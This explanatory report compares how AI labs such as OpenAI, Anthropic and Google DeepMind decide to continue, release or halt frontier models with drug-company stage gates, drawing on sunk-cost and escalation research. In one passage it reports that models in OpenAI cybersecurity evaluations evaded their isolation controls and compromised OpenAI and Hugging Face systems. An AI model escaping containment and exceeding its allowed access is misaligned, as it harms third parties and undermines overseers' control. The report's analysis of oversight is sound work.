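# How Sunk Costs, Project Champions and Hierarchy Affect AI Labs' Decisions to Release or Halt Models, and What Drug Companies' Reforms Suggest

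## How AI labs and drug companies decide to go ahead or stop

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day. A handful of companies, the AI labs, build nearly all of them and largely decide for themselves whether to continue training a model and whether to release it. A formal choice to continue, release, delay or stop is a go/no-go decision. A gate is a point a project may not pass until someone has made that decision on stated evidence. At the labs, the people who judge the evidence often work with or under the people who built the model, so money already spent, the project team's advocacy, rank and launch dates can all put pressure on the decision.

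Drug companies have faced the same pressures for decades. They spend years and large sums on projects that mostly fail, and some have rebuilt their procedures to stop weak projects sooner. How much AI labs could learn from them depends on how similar their decisions are.

### How a frontier model is made, and where someone can stop it

A language model begins as a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, engineers run huge amounts of text and other data through the network, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network better predicts what comes next. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes the next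 steps in its entry for the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* as fitting the model to human preferences after pre-training and then "red-teaming" it, which means having testers attack it to find its failures. Testers also measure dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking. The lab's own staff then start using the model before it goes to customers.

Labs follow this order less strictly in practice than on paper. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, has outside experts grade nine AI companies in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index reports OpenAI's disclosure that external testing of a model "was only completed after some period of broad internal use".

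Managers at an AI lab can stop a model at four points. They can cancel a pre-training run before it starts or end it early, hold back or interrupt reinforcement learning, keep the trained model from the lab's own employees, or decline to release it. After release, the lab can still cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one whose weights people have downloaded.

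Release is the most developed of these gates, but the earlier ones have become more important as models have become able to do damage before customers use them. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* now sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI interrupted reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026. It also describes a monitoring system in which an automated alarm about a likely breach of a critical security boundary pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Staff well below the chief executive can therefore stop a run, at least temporarily. A month later, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*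 that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would require someone to decide whether the run continues rather than only allowing someone to stop it.

### OpenAI's chain, from test results to release

Most leading labs have published a safety framework, a set of rules that link a model's dangerous capabilities to the protections it requires. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists features these frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for evaluations, and some form of internal and external oversight. OpenAI has published its decision process in enough detail to follow each step.

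OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. It addresses harms on the scale of at least thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. For each ability, OpenAI sets two thresholds, High and Critical, that trigger stronger protections or a halt. A model reaches High if, for example, it could enable a novice with basic technical training to create a known biological threat. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards in place before it deploys the model. A model reaches Critical if it poses dangers with no ready precedent, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Safeguards must then be in place during development too, and OpenAI must halt development until it has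 specified adequate ones. In September 2026, OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* that it had classified a model as Critical for the first time, because of its hacking ability.

OpenAI starts with automated tests, setting in advance a score for each that indicates the model may have crossed a capability threshold. The testers want to learn what a determined attacker could get out of the model, so they use a version that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools. Even so, OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several parts of the company. The group can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive" such as expert red-teaming or a laboratory study by outsiders. The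 group also judges how sound the tests were, so the scores alone don't determine its decision.

If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This describes the ways the harm could occur, the protections against each, how well they work, and how much risk remains. The group may then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI wants these recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk.

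The framework does not specify which team writes the two reports, although whoever writes them largely determines what the group sees. Who does this work is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists.

"OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or a designee, makes the go/no-go decision. Leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and it accepts any remaining risk. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster", so the group cannot block a launch by delaying its review. Leadership appoints the group's members to renewable one-year terms and also appoints the chair, who makes the final decisions within the group.

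The reviewers therefore owe their seats to the person they advise, though this is not evidence that any of them has given way. An override, in which senior management goes ahead against the reviewers' advice, would not prove bias or pressure either, since a chief executive may honestly read the same evidence differently. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless recommends that OpenAI take the power of override away from its leadership. Even if managers act in good faith, a review they can set aside gives little protection when they are wrong to reject the reviewers' advice.

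The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above leadership. It can look into the process, review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the process does not require the committee to approve a release beforehand. The committee's power is mainly to have decisions reversed, which depends on it learning of a problem in time.

A second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, is more categorical. If the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model until further safeguards bring the risk down. But the document refers back to the chain just described for the details of who governs deployment. More recently, in November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire had begun independent evaluations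 of the models' alignment and of the company's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has also announced that it will revise the Preparedness Framework.

### Who decides at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

At Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, the Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive in charge of carrying out the company's safety framework, approves development and deployment decisions based on risk assessments. The chief executive has the final say on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the plans that follow from it. Both then share the decision and the underlying report with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the board. The Future of Life Institute could not establish whether the board or the trust can veto such a decision.

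In one case, the officer and the chief executive cannot approve the risk report alone. If a major part of Anthropic's justification for going ahead is that its model adds little to the risk competitors already create, the board and the trust must also explicitly approve the report. This moves the decision upwards when competitors' behaviour would make a release easiest to rationalise. Anthropic also commits to an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers check only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were right.

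Google DeepMind has published less about how it makes these decisions. Its framework permits external deployment only after "the appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable, but the Future of Life Institute found no role named as the decision-maker. An earlier version of the framework named several internal councils, including the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, that would review and approve response plans. In the current version, the institute found no named board committee for risk and no audit function, and its reviewers remain unsure which body, if any, could halt a deployment independently of the executives.

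These findings cover what the companies had made public by June 3, 2026. The institute worked from company documents, press reports and a survey, and it could not verify the companies' claims. Google DeepMind may well have a clear chain of command that it has not published, but an outsider cannot tell who decided to release a model or whether anyone advised against it.

### How a drug gets from candidate to market

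A drug starts as one compound among thousands. Chemists and biologists test compounds against a target in the body, improve the promising ones, choose a candidate and test it in animals for toxic effects. Before a company in the United States may test the candidate in people, it must submit its data and trial plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has 30 days to object. An ethics board must also approve the plan.

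Phase I usually involves giving the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a tolerable dose. In Phase II the company gives the drug to patients, typically up to a few hundred, to see whether it appears to work. Phase III involves hundreds or thousands of patients, usually in a randomised comparison with a placebo or an existing treatment, and produces the main evidence for approval. Around nine in ten drug candidates that enter Phase I never reach the market. The pass rate is lowest at Phase II, where a company first gets serious evidence of whether the drug does anything for the disease.

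Before each phase, the project team presents its data to a committee of senior managers, typically the heads of research, clinical development, regulatory affairs and commercial operations. Companies differ in who has a vote. Phase III costs far more than earlier phases, so top executives commonly decide themselves whether to start it. The team's leaders may have worked on the compound for years and know its data better than anyone on the committee. As a further safeguard, large trials have an independent data monitoring committee. It reviews the results as they accumulate, while the company and the doctors remain blind to them, and can recommend stopping the trial.

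The company decides whether to keep funding a drug. The regulator decides whether the company may test the drug on people and, later, whether it may sell it, for which disease and with what warnings. The FDA can suspend a trial, but it cannot order a company to continue one. It can therefore block a bad drug that a company wants to pursue, but it cannot revive a good drug that a company has dropped.

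AI labs face no equivalent licensing regime. California's frontier AI law, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute, requires large developers to describe how they review risk assessments when they decide to deploy a model, but the developer still makes the decision. Governments sometimes intervene after a release. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security.

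### Two ways to be wrong

A false go is continuing or releasing something that should have been stopped, and a false stop is stopping something that should have gone ahead. A decision counts as either one only if a fair reading of the evidence at the gate already favoured the other choice. A bad result is not enough, because a company that starts ten reasonable Phase III trials will see several fail without having made a poor decision.

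Pfizer's torcetrapib is a plausible false go. The drug raised "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer took it into a Phase III trial with about 15,000 patients although earlier trials had shown it also raised blood pressure. In December 2006 the company stopped the trial on the advice of its monitoring board, after 82 deaths among patients taking the drug against 51 in the comparison group. AstraZeneca's olaparib shows the opposite error. The company dropped planned Phase III trials in ovarian cancer in 2011, when Phase II results suggested the drug would not lengthen patients' lives. A later analysis found that it delayed the cancer's progression much more in patients with inherited BRCA mutations. AstraZeneca revived the drug in 2013, and American and European regulators approved it the following year.

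The best recent candidate for a false go in AI is a set of internal cybersecurity evaluations at OpenAI. The company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that it ran them on its own models with reduced safeguards to see the full extent of their abilities. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI does not call the go-ahead a mistake, and a test of dangerous abilities has to let the model show them. Still, OpenAI has since acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all training and other model runs involving tools. It now requires stronger isolation for such work, and by that standard the evaluations should have waited.

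False stops are harder to find, because people rarely learn whether a shelved project would have succeeded. Olaparib is a known case only because AstraZeneca resumed work on it. In AI, the nearest case may be GPT-2, a text generator. OpenAI withheld the full version in February 2019 for fear of misuse and released it that November, having seen no strong evidence that people were misusing the smaller versions. Critics thought the delay was unnecessary, though OpenAI had presented it as an experiment in responsible disclosure. The nine-month delay did little harm, so it was at most a mild false stop. A company trying to count its errors can therefore tally the failures it pursued, but must guess how many of its abandoned projects would have succeeded.

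### Why compare the two industries

AI labs and drug companies face similar decisions about whether to go ahead or stop. A late-stage drug trial and a frontier training run can each absorb hundreds of millions of dollars before anyone knows whether the result is usable. The tests are noisy in both fields. A Phase II trial with 200 patients can miss a real benefit or show a spurious one, and a capability test can miss what a better-equipped user would later get out of the model. In both fields, the people who understand a project best have put years into it and most want it to go ahead, so decision-makers need their account but can't accept it without question. The main weakness of the comparison is that the losses from a failed drug fall mostly on the company that paid for it, whereas a harmful model may hurt people who had no part in the decision.

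## How money already spent bears on the decision to continue

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no present choice can recover. In standard economics it has no place in a go/no-go decision. A company should continue a project only if the gains it can still expect exceed the costs it has yet to pay plus the losses it can expect from going ahead. If p is the chance of success, V the payoff, C the remaining cost and L the expected losses, the company should continue only if

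p × V > C + L

Suppose a company has spent $100 million on a drug and must spend another $300 million on the remaining trials. If the drug has a 10% chance of earning $2 billion, its expected earnings are $200 million. That is less than the trials would cost, so the company should stop. The first $100 million is gone whether or not the company continues, so a manager's objection that stopping would waste it is not a reason to go on. Stopping leaves the company down $100 million, while continuing leaves it down $200 million on average, since it will have spent $400 million and earned back $200 million.

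Few managers would say outright that a project must continue because it has already cost so much, but past spending can also affect the decision by raising the estimate of success. If the project team puts the drug's chances at 20% instead of 10%, the expected gain becomes 400 and the same rule favours going ahead, since the break-even point is 15%. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error, because it is in the probability, which is a matter of judgement. A committee that wants to guard against sunk costs therefore has to ask how the team arrived at 20%.

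### What the experiments found

In 1976 the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play a finance executive at a struggling company. Half of them chose which of two product lines would receive $10 million, and the other half read that someone else had chosen. Staw then showed them five years of results, in which the chosen line had either recovered or kept losing money, and asked them to divide another $20 million between the two. When the chosen line had kept losing money, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the choice. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people put in more money to avoid admitting that their first decision was wrong. Researchers use the term escalation of commitment for putting more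 into a failing project because of what has already gone into it.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the result. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, ran Staw's scenario in Polish with 365 people, about one and a half times as many as in the original. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing better, regardless of who had made the first choice. However, the study left out a step in which Staw had asked the responsible students to justify their first decision, an omission that may matter if self-justification drives the effect. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. FORRT's entry on Staw's original paper, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, also lists a 2022 experiment on changing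 the decision-maker, which had mixed results.

The best-known evidence on sunk costs, as distinct from personal responsibility, comes from Arkes and Blumer's *The Psychology of Sunk Cost* (1985). They asked one group of students to imagine running an aviation company that had completed 90% of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar when a competitor began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the last 10% anyway. A second group read about the same competitor but had not started a plane, and only 10 of 60 said they would spend $1 million on one.

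The two groups' choices differed in more than the money already spent. For the first group, $1 million finished a $10 million plane. For the second, it paid for the whole plane, which they may have expected to be worse. Arkes and Blumer reran the second version with a $10 million plane, and again 10 of 60 people said yes. But that change also raised the remaining cost tenfold, and a sensible manager might pay $1 million to finish a plane that is not worth $10 million to build.

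Their theatre experiment avoids this problem. A ticket seller at Ohio University charged season-ticket buyers either the full $15 or one of two discounted prices, in a random order set beforehand. Over the first half of the season, full-price buyers used 4.11 tickets on average, against about 3.3 in the two discount groups. Everyone held the same tickets, so apart from chance, only the price paid could explain the difference. But each group had fewer than 20 people, and the difference was no longer significant in the second half of the season.

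Arkes and Blumer also found inflated estimates like the one that changes the decision in the drug example. Students who had already put money into the plane gave it a 41% chance of financial success on average, compared with 34% among students who had not. The researchers could not tell whether optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. If past spending raised the estimate for the drug by the same proportion, it would go from 10% to 12%, still short of the 15% the drug needs. A bias this modest would change only decisions that were already close.

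Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, pooled 98 results from studies of the sunk-cost effect and found clear evidence for it. Its size differed between decisions to use something already paid for, such as a theatre ticket, and decisions to put more into an unfinished project.

Much of this research uses imaginary money, and that seems to matter. In *Sunk cost in investment decisions* (Negrini, Riedl and Wibral, 2022), participants with a real financial stake were less likely to continue if they had invested more at the start. The usual bias did appear in the study's hypothetical scenarios. But real stakes do not always remove it. In *Evaluating the sunk cost effect* (Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell, 2021), people worked to earn a lottery and were then offered a plainly better one in exchange, but 23% kept the worse one. Only about a third of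 the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

The laboratory evidence therefore suggests that the sunk cost effect is real but appears in some settings and not in others. It can't establish how a company will behave when its own money is at stake and several people share the decision.

### Whether gates help

Companies use review points, called gates, partly to stop weak projects before spending too much on them. For the doctoral study *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, Schmidt (1996) took 285 businesspeople through a product decision with three review points. Those who were personally responsible for the project were generally more willing to continue it, so the tendency appears among businesspeople as well as students.

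*Stage-Gate Escalation* (Klingebiel and Esser, 2020) examines how the phone maker Sony Ericsson allocated money to new products at real gate reviews. Early in a project, so much was uncertain that reviewers had little evidence to disprove the business case. Better information came later, but by then people were concentrating on finishing the product and tended not to update the case. When someone did revise a forecast downwards, the project drew more attention from the organisation, which seemed to make cancellation less likely. Klingebiel and Esser found the same patterns in data from a second company.

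The last of these observations is the best reason to suspect that a gate can itself increase commitment, since the review that exposes a weakness may also rally people to fix it. But the study covered two companies, and both had gates. Without a comparable company that had none, it can show that gates sometimes fail to prevent escalation, but not whether they cause it. The timing problem probably applies to AI labs too. Before a large training run, staff have little evidence with which to challenge the plan, and by the time test results arrive, others may already be preparing the launch.

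### Evidence from delayed drug trials

The effect of past spending is hard to measure in real companies because they spend more on the projects they believe in. If well-funded projects survive more often, the reason may only be that managers picked well. Guenzel and Liu (2024), in *Excess Commitment in R&D*, a paper presented at the National Bureau of Economic Research, avoided this problem by looking for spending that rose for reasons unrelated to a drug's merits.

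Guenzel and Liu used delays in clinical trials, which raise costs because the company has to pay staff and monitor patients for longer. Companies enter an expected completion date in a public US register when a trial begins, and the unexpected delay is the gap between that date and the actual one. The average trial finished almost a year late. Guenzel and Liu collected more than 11,000 projects by US-based companies that had completed a Phase I or Phase II trial. They kept only trials that had met their goals, so that a failed trial could not explain why a company stopped a project.

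Companies dropped 31% of these projects before the end of the next phase. A delay longer by one standard deviation, a measure of how much delays varied, lowered that share by about 4 percentage points. So a project that had run well over its schedule was more likely to continue than a similar one that had finished on time.

However, a delay might be a good sign, because a team that tests several doses may take longer and learn more about its drug. Guenzel and Liu therefore isolated delays caused by crowding at the hospitals and clinics where the trials took place. When other trials compete for the same patients, staff and equipment, a trial slows down for reasons unrelated to the drug. An increase of one standard deviation in crowding added nearly four months to a trial. When they used only the part of the delay predicted by crowding, they found an effect of similar size. The effect also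 held when they counted only crowding from trials of drugs for unrelated diseases, so a boom in one field of medicine is unlikely to explain both the crowding and the continued projects.

They also checked other innocent explanations. Late projects did not have better independent forecasts of approval or higher expected sales, and their teams had not tested significantly more doses. Nor could a lack of alternatives explain the effect, which was almost the same among companies with more than ten projects. Delay also uses up part of a drug's patent life, which should, if anything, make the project less attractive.

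One weakness of the design is that Guenzel and Liu measured the change in crowding up to the year each trial actually ended. When a trial ran long for some other reason, crowding had more time to build up, so the measure partly depends on the delay it is meant to explain. The checks on drug quality make this less worrying, but they cannot rule out every difference between projects.

The effect was about twice as large when the same chief executive was in charge at the start and end of the trial. The difference just missed statistical significance at the usual 5% level, but it fits Staw's idea that personal responsibility matters. That makes his result more credible than the failed replication alone would suggest.

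*In Too Deep* (Guenzel, 2025) found a similar pattern in company takeovers, where the cost was money. In some deals the buyer agrees to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so a rise or fall in the stock market before completion changes the price by chance. When these movements raised the price from the lower to the upper quartile, buyers were 8% to 9% less likely to sell the acquired business later.

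These effects are moderate. A 4-point change in the rate of stopping means most companies would have made the same choice with or without the delay. Guenzel and Liu found that companies that stayed with delayed projects started fewer new ones, especially for other diseases. But not every extra continuation was a false go. The additional drugs that reached the market showed no statistically significant increase in harmful side effects, and some treated rare diseases with few or no existing treatments.

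### When continuing is reasonable

A company that has spent 100 on a drug has usually learned something about it. If the early trials went well, the chance of success is higher than it was at the start, and the company should use the higher figure because of what the trials showed, regardless of what they cost. It can check whether the money spent is also influencing its estimate by asking whether someone who had seen the same results, but had paid nothing for them, would give the same figure.

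Stopping a project can also make it harder to resume later. The team disperses, the trial sites take on other work, and restarting may cost more than continuing would have. AstraZeneca revived olaparib two years after shelving it, but not every project can be revived after such a delay. A committee should therefore apply the forward-looking rule to the next stage as well as to all the remaining work.

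In the drug example, suppose the company can split the remaining 300 into a first trial costing 50, which would show for certain whether the drug works, and a second costing 250. In the one case in ten where the drug works, the company pays for the second trial and earns 2,000, a gain of 1,750. Ten percent of 1,750 is 175, and subtracting the 50 for the first trial leaves an expected profit of 125. The project is therefore worth continuing through the first trial, although it would not be if the company had to commit the full 300 now.

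Real trials are never so conclusive, and the argument is easy to abuse because a team can nearly always propose one more test. The argument holds only if the company will stop when the result is bad, and Sony Ericsson's experience gives some reason to doubt that it will.

Reputation gives managers another reason to continue a failing project. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, found that people place more trust in decision-makers who stick with a failing course of action, and that those decision-makers also prove more trustworthy. A manager may therefore gain by continuing a project that loses money for the company, which is rational for the manager and not a sunk-cost bias.

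The drug trials show some sign that worries about reputation play a part. Delay had a stronger effect on chief executives whose personal wealth depended more on the share price, which Guenzel and Liu attribute to a fear that investors would read a cancellation as bad news about the company or its leader. But younger chief executives, who have more of their careers ahead of them, did not respond more strongly than older ones, so worries about reputation are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

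Explaining sunk costs to managers will not help if they continue projects to advance their careers. It may not help much even when the cause is a simple bias, since Arkes and Blumer found that students who had taken economics courses were just as prone to the sunk cost effect.

### Why the order of costs favours releasing a model

Drug companies and AI labs spend the most money at different stages. *Sunk-Cost Bias and Knowing When to Terminate a Research Project* (Perignat and Fleming, 2022) notes that clinical studies are the greatest cost in drug development. Phase III is the most expensive of these studies. When the drug company in the example decides whether to begin its last trials, three-quarters of its spending still lies ahead, so stopping saves 300. An AI lab deciding whether to release a finished model has already paid for the training run, so stopping saves very little.

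Suppose a lab has spent 900 training a model and needs another 20 to launch it. The model is disappointing, and the lab expects to earn only 300 from it after paying to run it for customers. The project will lose 620 overall if the lab releases the model and 900 if it doesn't. The lab should therefore release it, because doing so leaves the lab 280 better off, even if nobody there feels any attachment to the 900 already spent.

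The risk of harm can change whether the lab should release the model. If the release has a 1% chance of causing damage worth 40,000, the expected loss is 400, which exceeds the revenue of 300 and is enough to justify holding the model back. But most of the damage would fall on people outside the lab. If the lab expects to bear only a tenth of it, through lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation, it will count an expected loss of 40 instead of 400 and release the model anyway.

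The lab could also wait. Suppose stronger safeguards cost 50, the delay reduces revenue from 300 to 250, and the chance of serious damage falls from 1% to 0.1%. The three choices compare as follows, leaving out the 900 in every case.

| Choice | Net gain, counting all the harm | Net gain, counting the lab's tenth |
|---|---:|---:|
| Release now | −120 | 240 |
| Release later with stronger safeguards | 140 | 176 |
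| Never release | 0 | 0 |

Waiting for the safeguards is the best choice when everyone's losses are counted, but the lab does best by releasing at once. These figures are invented, and a lab that expected to bear more of the damage, or lost less by waiting, would choose differently. The general pull towards release does not depend on the figures, however. Once a company has paid most of the cost, it can save little by stopping, so only the expected harm can give it a reason to stop.

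Putting a price on harm is difficult in practice. In this example, releasing the model immediately does more good than harm only if the chance of damage is below 0.7%, and probably no test of a model's abilities could distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 1% chance. This is a reason to rely on a capability threshold, as the labs' safety frameworks do, whatever revenue the lab expects. The lab then doesn't have to estimate the harm precisely, though it still has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough.

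Drug companies reach a similar position after Phase III. By then they have spent nearly all the development money, and applying for approval costs relatively little. A company looking only at its own future costs and gains will want to go ahead with a doubtful drug, much as the lab wants to release its model. In the drug industry, however, the regulator makes the decision at that point. Companies rely on their own gates mainly at earlier stages, when stopping still saves them money.

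For an AI lab, the closest equivalent to the gate before Phase III is the decision to start a large training run. Someone who raises a safety concern at that stage can argue that stopping would save the lab the 900. At the release gate, stopping would save almost nothing, and the lab would lose revenue.

### Models that labs dropped for weak performance

Meta abandoned Llama 4 Behemoth, an expensive model, after training it, which would be rare if sunk costs dominated labs' decisions. In April 2025, while still training Behemoth, the company previewed it and said it had nearly two trillion weights. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had postponed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. In July The New York Times reported that Meta had finished training it but was holding it back because of poor internal results, and that the teams working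 on it had stopped running new tests. Meta moved on to other models without releasing it.

The Information reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had also abandoned a model called Arrakis, which was meant to be cheaper to run, after it proved less efficient than expected.

So a large sunk cost does not make release inevitable, but these cases don't show that labs are free of the bias. Meta spent months trying to rescue Behemoth and gave up only after bringing in new AI leaders who had not been responsible for starting the project. This fits the drug trials, where delay had less effect under a new chief executive, but a single case can't establish that the new leaders were the reason Meta stopped. Meta had also already benefited from the model by using its outputs to train a smaller one. And a weak flagship release might have damaged its reputation, in which case the forward-looking rule favoured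 stopping too. Labs do not publish lists of the models they shelve, so outsiders can't tell how often they persist with a poor one.

By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, its largest model at the time, in February 2025, and said that it was very expensive to run. Less than two months later, the company announced that it would withdraw the model from its service for software developers because a newer one did similar work at much lower cost. The release could reflect reluctance to waste an expensive training run. But based on the worked example, an unbiased lab would also release a model it had already paid for and withdraw it when running it was no longer worthwhile.

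The problem with all of these models was disappointing performance rather than danger. Weak performance reduces what a lab can earn, so stopping is in the lab's interest. A highly capable model that could do serious damage may bring in large revenues while others bear most of the risk. A lab's willingness to drop a poor model is therefore little evidence of whether it would hold back a dangerous one. Cases where labs have stopped models on safety grounds, such as OpenAI's two-week interruption of reinforcement learning in 2026, are better evidence.

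Long-term spending commitments add to the pressure. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and the company expected to end that year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. A lab with such commitments needs income from new models, so every delay becomes more expensive. This is not a sunk-cost bias, because the bills are still to come and missing them would have real consequences.

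Commitments to buy computing power also weaken the case for cancelling a training run before it starts. If a lab must pay for its chips whether or not it uses them, cancelling the run no longer saves their price. The decision becomes less like the one before a Phase III trial, when stopping can still save the cost of the trial, and more like the one at release, when the money for training is already spent. While computing power is scarce, the lab still has a good reason to drop a weak model, because doing so frees capacity for a better one or for paying customers. It loses that reason if it has more capacity than it can use.

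## How a project's own team shapes the evidence

If a project team estimates a drug's chance of success at 20% instead of 10%, the review committee rarely has its own estimate to compare. The team usually designed the studies, ran them and wrote the summary. A champion is a person or team that argues for a project inside the organisation and has a stake in its going ahead. Champions seldom need to falsify anything to get a favourable hearing, because many of the legitimate choices they make before the committee sees a result can favour the project.

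### What a champion controls without lying

A champion can shape the evidence by choosing the tests. In *Unlocking Productivity in Biopharmaceutical R&D*, a report by Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and executives of the drug company Bristol-Myers Squibb, Tollman, Panier and colleagues warn that a team rewarded for reaching an early milestone may test a drug against a condition for which the company will never register it, or drop an informative but slow part of a trial. According to *First-in-human to proof-of-concept* (2026), companies reward project leaders for speed, so the leaders skip small early studies of how a drug acts in the body, even when there is a good scientific case for them. At an AI lab, a team could test a model's hacking skill with few attempts and basic tools, and truthfully report that it failed. The committee would not know whether the model could have succeeded with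 more attempts and better tools.

The choice of comparison matters as much. Suppose that 20% of novices can plan a dangerous laboratory procedure using only a search engine, 28% can with a lab's previous model, and 30% can with its new one. The team can truthfully report that the new model raises that share by 2 percentage points over the previous model or by 10 over a search engine. Drug companies similarly choose whether to test a drug against a placebo or against the best existing treatment.

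The team may also decide when testing ends. If it stops as soon as the results look good and carries on when they look bad, it will get good results more often than the project deserves.

Finally, the team describes the result. If a test is inconclusive, one team may write that it found no clear evidence of a dangerous ability, and another that it could not rule one out. *The hidden pitfalls of unconscious bias in drug development*, by the consultancy Alacrita, describes teams that loosen their own criteria as a project falters, for example by accepting two doses a day for a drug they had planned as once-daily. Tollman and colleagues add that champions may blame a drug's weaknesses on a lack of funding, which turns a bad result into a reason to spend more. Champions also meet key decision-makers before the formal review to line up support. Bristol-Myers Squibb abolished these meetings after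 concluding that they left little real debate for the review itself.

Most of these choices can be reasonably defended. The regulator may want a placebo trial, and the schedule may allow only a small test. A committee that reads only the final report therefore can't tell selective choices from reasonable ones. It would also need to know which tests the team considered and rejected, and what the team had planned to count as success.

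### Progression-seeking and truth-seeking

Drug researchers distinguish progression-seeking teams, which choose tests and readings of the evidence that move a project to its next stage, from truth-seeking teams, which choose tests that would show early whether the project will fail. The purest truth-seeking test is what *A primer for academic entrepreneurs on academic-industrial partnerships* calls a killer experiment, one designed to disprove the idea behind the project. For example, if a cancer drug is supposed to work by blocking a certain protein, the team can try it on cancer cells that lack the protein. If the drug kills those cells just as well, the theory is wrong. A progression-seeking team would instead repeat the experiment on the same kind of cells the drug had already worked on.

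*Progression-seeking bias and rational optimism in research and development* (Lendrem, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) is among the works that call the first tendency a bias. Tollman and colleagues consider it a rational response to how companies reward people. A drug takes about eight years to get from its first test in people to registration. Companies can't wait that long to decide on bonuses and promotions, so they reward people for reaching milestones along the way. Someone whose drug advances gains money and reputation, while someone who stops a drug gains nothing and may lose standing. In 2025 BCG added that targets for the number of drugs in development have the same effect. This is pressure more than bias, since a team member might see the drug's weaknesses clearly and still recommend the next trial.

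McMeekin, Lendrem and colleagues (2020), in *Schrödinger's Pipeline and the Outsourcing of Pharmaceutical Innovation*, argue that the problem is probably worse in a start-up with a single drug, whose owners often hope to sell the company and so have reason to play down the risks. They also point out that when money and staff are limited, a failing drug uses resources that could go to a better one, which no single project team would notice. In the 1990s companies halved the time it took to develop a drug, yet research productivity fell. McMeekin and colleagues attribute the fall to a focus on speeding up the few successes instead of stopping the many failures sooner. However, regulators and insurers were also becoming more demanding, so progression-seeking can't explain all of the decline.

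BCG has some evidence that companies' judgement matters. Its researchers looked for features that predicted whether a drug would succeed. *R&D productivity* (2014), a commentary from EFPIA, the European drug industry's association, gives the sample as 842 molecules from 416 companies. According to Tollman and colleagues, the strongest predictors concerned how well the organisation worked, including how it made decisions. But this is a correlation, and a company with better drugs may find it easier to be candid about its failures. BCG also sells advice on organisation, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

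The people who choose between drug projects do recognise the problem. For *Trends, challenges, and success factors in pharmaceutical portfolio management* (2023), published in the journal *Drug Discovery Today*, Bieske, Zinner and colleagues surveyed 92 practitioners at drug and biotechnology companies online. They covered 13 common biases, and most respondents had seen a wide range of them in decisions they took part in. The five they observed most often were:

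- confirmation bias, or discounting evidence against what one already believes;
- champion bias, or giving too much weight to a champion's personal view or past successes;
- misaligned incentives, such as executive pay that conflicts with shareholders' interests;
- consensus bias, in which a leader overestimates how far the group shares the leader's preferences;
- groupthink, in which the wish to agree leads a group to an irrational decision.

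The study defines champion bias as an error by the people who listen to the champion. A committee can make this error even when the champion is scrupulous, for instance by approving a weak drug because its leader's previous drug succeeded. Misaligned incentives are not strictly a bias. The sunk-cost fallacy was also on the list but did not make the top five, although people may simply find it harder to notice than a colleague's enthusiasm.

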